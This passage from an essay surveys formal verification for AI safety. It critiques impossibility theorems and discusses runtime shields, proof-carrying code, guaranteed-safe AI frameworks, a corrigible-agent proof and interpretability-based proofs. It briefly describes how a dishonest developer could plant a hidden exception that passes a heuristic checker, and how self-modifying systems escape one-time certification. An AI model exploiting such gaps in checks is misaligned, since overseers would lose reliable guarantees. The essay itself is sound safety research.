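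Her experiment has the same problem. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at 0.5 or more on a square of inputs. Interval bounds proved this on sub-squares covering up to 49% of the area and failed on those covering 64% or more, which she presents as confirmation of the trilemma. But as with Soltanalian's one-layer networks, the extreme values lie where boundaries cross, and the 32 ReLUs and the four sides of the square give at most 630 crossings to evaluate. The experiment measured how loose interval bounds are on a network that a complete verifier can handle easily.

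Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single cases x, each consisting of an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, so it needs no quantifier over inputs. The ∀ comes from asking whether every compliant case has a proof in a given formal theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof in the theory.

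The proof follows a 1974 argument by Chaitin. If the theory contained a proof that K(x) > n for some x, a program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print x. The program's length is fixed apart from the digits of n, which take only 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. So a short program prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because a certificate only has to prove that the case x complies, P(x), not how complex it is, K(x). If the policy is that a car's chosen speed must not exceed 50 km/h, comparing two numbers proves compliance, however complex the rest of the scene is. If the conclusion were true, Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each case would be impossible to follow for high-complexity cases.

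Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five "pillars of impossibility". The computational one is sound as a worst-case theorem. For systems that can compute any Boolean function of m input bits, deciding whether every input gives a safe output is coNP-complete, and allowing an error rate below 2^(−m) doesn't help. Yao then claims that the error rate society would demand, one in a billion, falls in this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as m grows. The error rate 10^(−9) is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For larger m, deciding exactly whether the error rate is above or below a threshold is hard, but about three billion passed tests give 95% confidence that it is at most one in a billion.

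The geometric pillar is the claim that the parameters of robustly safe ReLU networks form a set of volume zero, so that training almost surely misses it. The proof assumes that the safety margin varies continuously with the parameters, but this implies that any network with margin to spare lies inside a small box of safe parameters, which has positive volume. For example, the claim that the output of the example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| never exceeds 0.75 has margin to spare. The output stays below 0.66 even if every weight changes by up to 10%, every added constant changes by up to 0.01, and inputs fall up to 0.01 outside their range. Yao's own simulation also contradicts the theorem. In it, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met his safety threshold, whereas random draws would almost surely never hit a set of volume zero.

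According to another of Yao's theorems, for any list of alignment techniques, some system remains unaligned under all of them. A technique that replaces every system with one that always gives the same safe answer is a counterexample, though the technique is useless in practice. The remaining pillars include the sound point that observing a million-to-one disaster once takes about a million independent samples. The claim that gains in capability generally reduce safety rests on an informal sketch.

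### Building a system together with its proof

Rice's theorem applies only to a class that contains both programs with the property and programs without it. A developer can avoid it by working in a class where every program has the property. Suppose a neural network chooses the push u in the one-dimensional control system, and a last line of code replaces values above 0.3 with 0.3 and values below −0.3 with −0.3. The push then stays within its limits for every network and every state, and the one-line proof requires no analysis of the network.

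*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) generalises this. It assumes a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system computes the model's output, runs the judge on it, and substitutes an approved default if the judge rejects it. For every model that always halts, the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. The guarantee requires an acceptable default for each input, which isn't always easy to find. For example, stopping may be the wrong default for a car on a motorway. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty.

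Gumbau Mezquita objects that such restrictions certify only one configuration, not what the system becomes after modifying itself. To address this, a developer can require a new certificate before each update takes effect. The system must then wait for each certificate, and it cannot adopt a safe update whose proof is too long to find or check.

In *proof-carrying code*, which Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it meets the customer's policy, and the customer checks the proof with a small program. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the length of the proof, however hard the proof was to find and whoever found it. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose building powerful AI this way. AI systems would write both the programs and the proofs, and people would have to trust only the checker and hardware designed to enforce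 the proved rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), describes a common framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certified claim is that, for every behaviour the world model allows, the system's effects satisfy the specification, or do so with at least a stated probability.

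The usefulness of a proof about a design depends on its conditions, as Nayebi's own proposal shows. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms that reward, in order of weight, deference to humans, access to the off switch, truthful messages, low impact and success at the task. For a single decision, he proves that every optimal agent waits for human approval and sends only true messages. For a sequence of decisions, he bounds the probability of a violation if the agent has learned the five terms approximately.

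That bound holds only if each of three safety margins exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights. The *discount factor* γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The smallest margin is at most the fourth-largest weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1 and γ below 1/9. The agent must therefore value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which rules out most long-term planning. The bound also multiplies the learning errors by a factor that, for such γ, exceeds 400 million after ten decisions.

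### Short proofs and short explanations

Some true universal claims probably have no short proof, as the section on evidence explained, but understanding how a network works can make a proof shorter. For example, one can show that N never exceeds 0.5 on a grid with steps of 0.001 by running it on all 251,001 pairs of inputs. Adding the two linear bounds from that section proves the same claim in one line and also covers the points between grid points.

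Gross and colleagues tested this connection in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists. Checking every list of four numbers below 64, for example, takes about 16.8 million runs. Many of their 102 computer-assisted proof strategies replaced part of this enumeration with an argument about what the weights do. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of its mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless noise, the part of the weights that no simple account explains. A proof has to assume the worst case for this noise at every stage, and these assumptions compound, which makes the method hard to extend to large models.

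The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, asks for less than a proof. Its *computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits one-to-one to strings of the same length, and the universal property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each output ends in n zeros with probability about 2^(−n), so a random circuit should have about 2^n exceptions. For n = 10 that is about 1,000, and the probability of finding none is around 10^(−445), so if a circuit has no exceptions, there is presumably a reason.

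The conjecture is that this reason can always take a short form. It states that there is a polynomial-time checker with two features:

- For every circuit with the property, some short string of advice makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

An ordinary proof system would meet both conditions if NP = coNP, so refuting the conjecture would require proving that the two classes differ. The conjecture may hold even if they differ, because the checker is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. For the same reason, the checker's acceptance is unsuitable as a certificate against a dishonest developer, who could look for a circuit with one hidden exception that the checker accepts. An accepted explanation would be evidence that a regularity isn't an accident. No one has proved the conjecture, and trained networks are not random circuits.

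### When the specification misses the threat

A proof covers only what its world model and specification describe, and a threat may lie outside both. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proofs covered faults in the code, not the success of the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk.

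The gap is larger where people and living things are involved. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful would require a formal definition of a harmful sequence, which in turn requires a way to predict what any sequence does in a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. More capable AI may help to find proofs, but the obstacles here are inadequate models and measurements.

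Supporters of provable safety reply that their proposals are narrower. They suggest a synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. The first is a claim about strings of letters and a list, so a program can check it exactly. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

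A second reply is to make the world model deliberately permissive, so that it allows everything that could really happen and more. The proof then applies to the real world without an exact simulation. However, the system may have to refuse many harmless actions. As with the drone model in the verification competition, only measurement can support the claim that the model leaves nothing out.

Someone also has to check that the machine in use is the one in the proof. A customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet can't see its weights, but the cryptographic proofs of correct computation from the previous section could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights. For a physical device, someone would have to inspect the hardware and protect it from tampering.

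These replies work best for rules about code, credentials and access, where the specification can state the whole requirement, and worst for harms that depend on how people interpret what they see. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and a verifier can't prove that a system avoids such harms without a formal definition of "misleading" that covers them.
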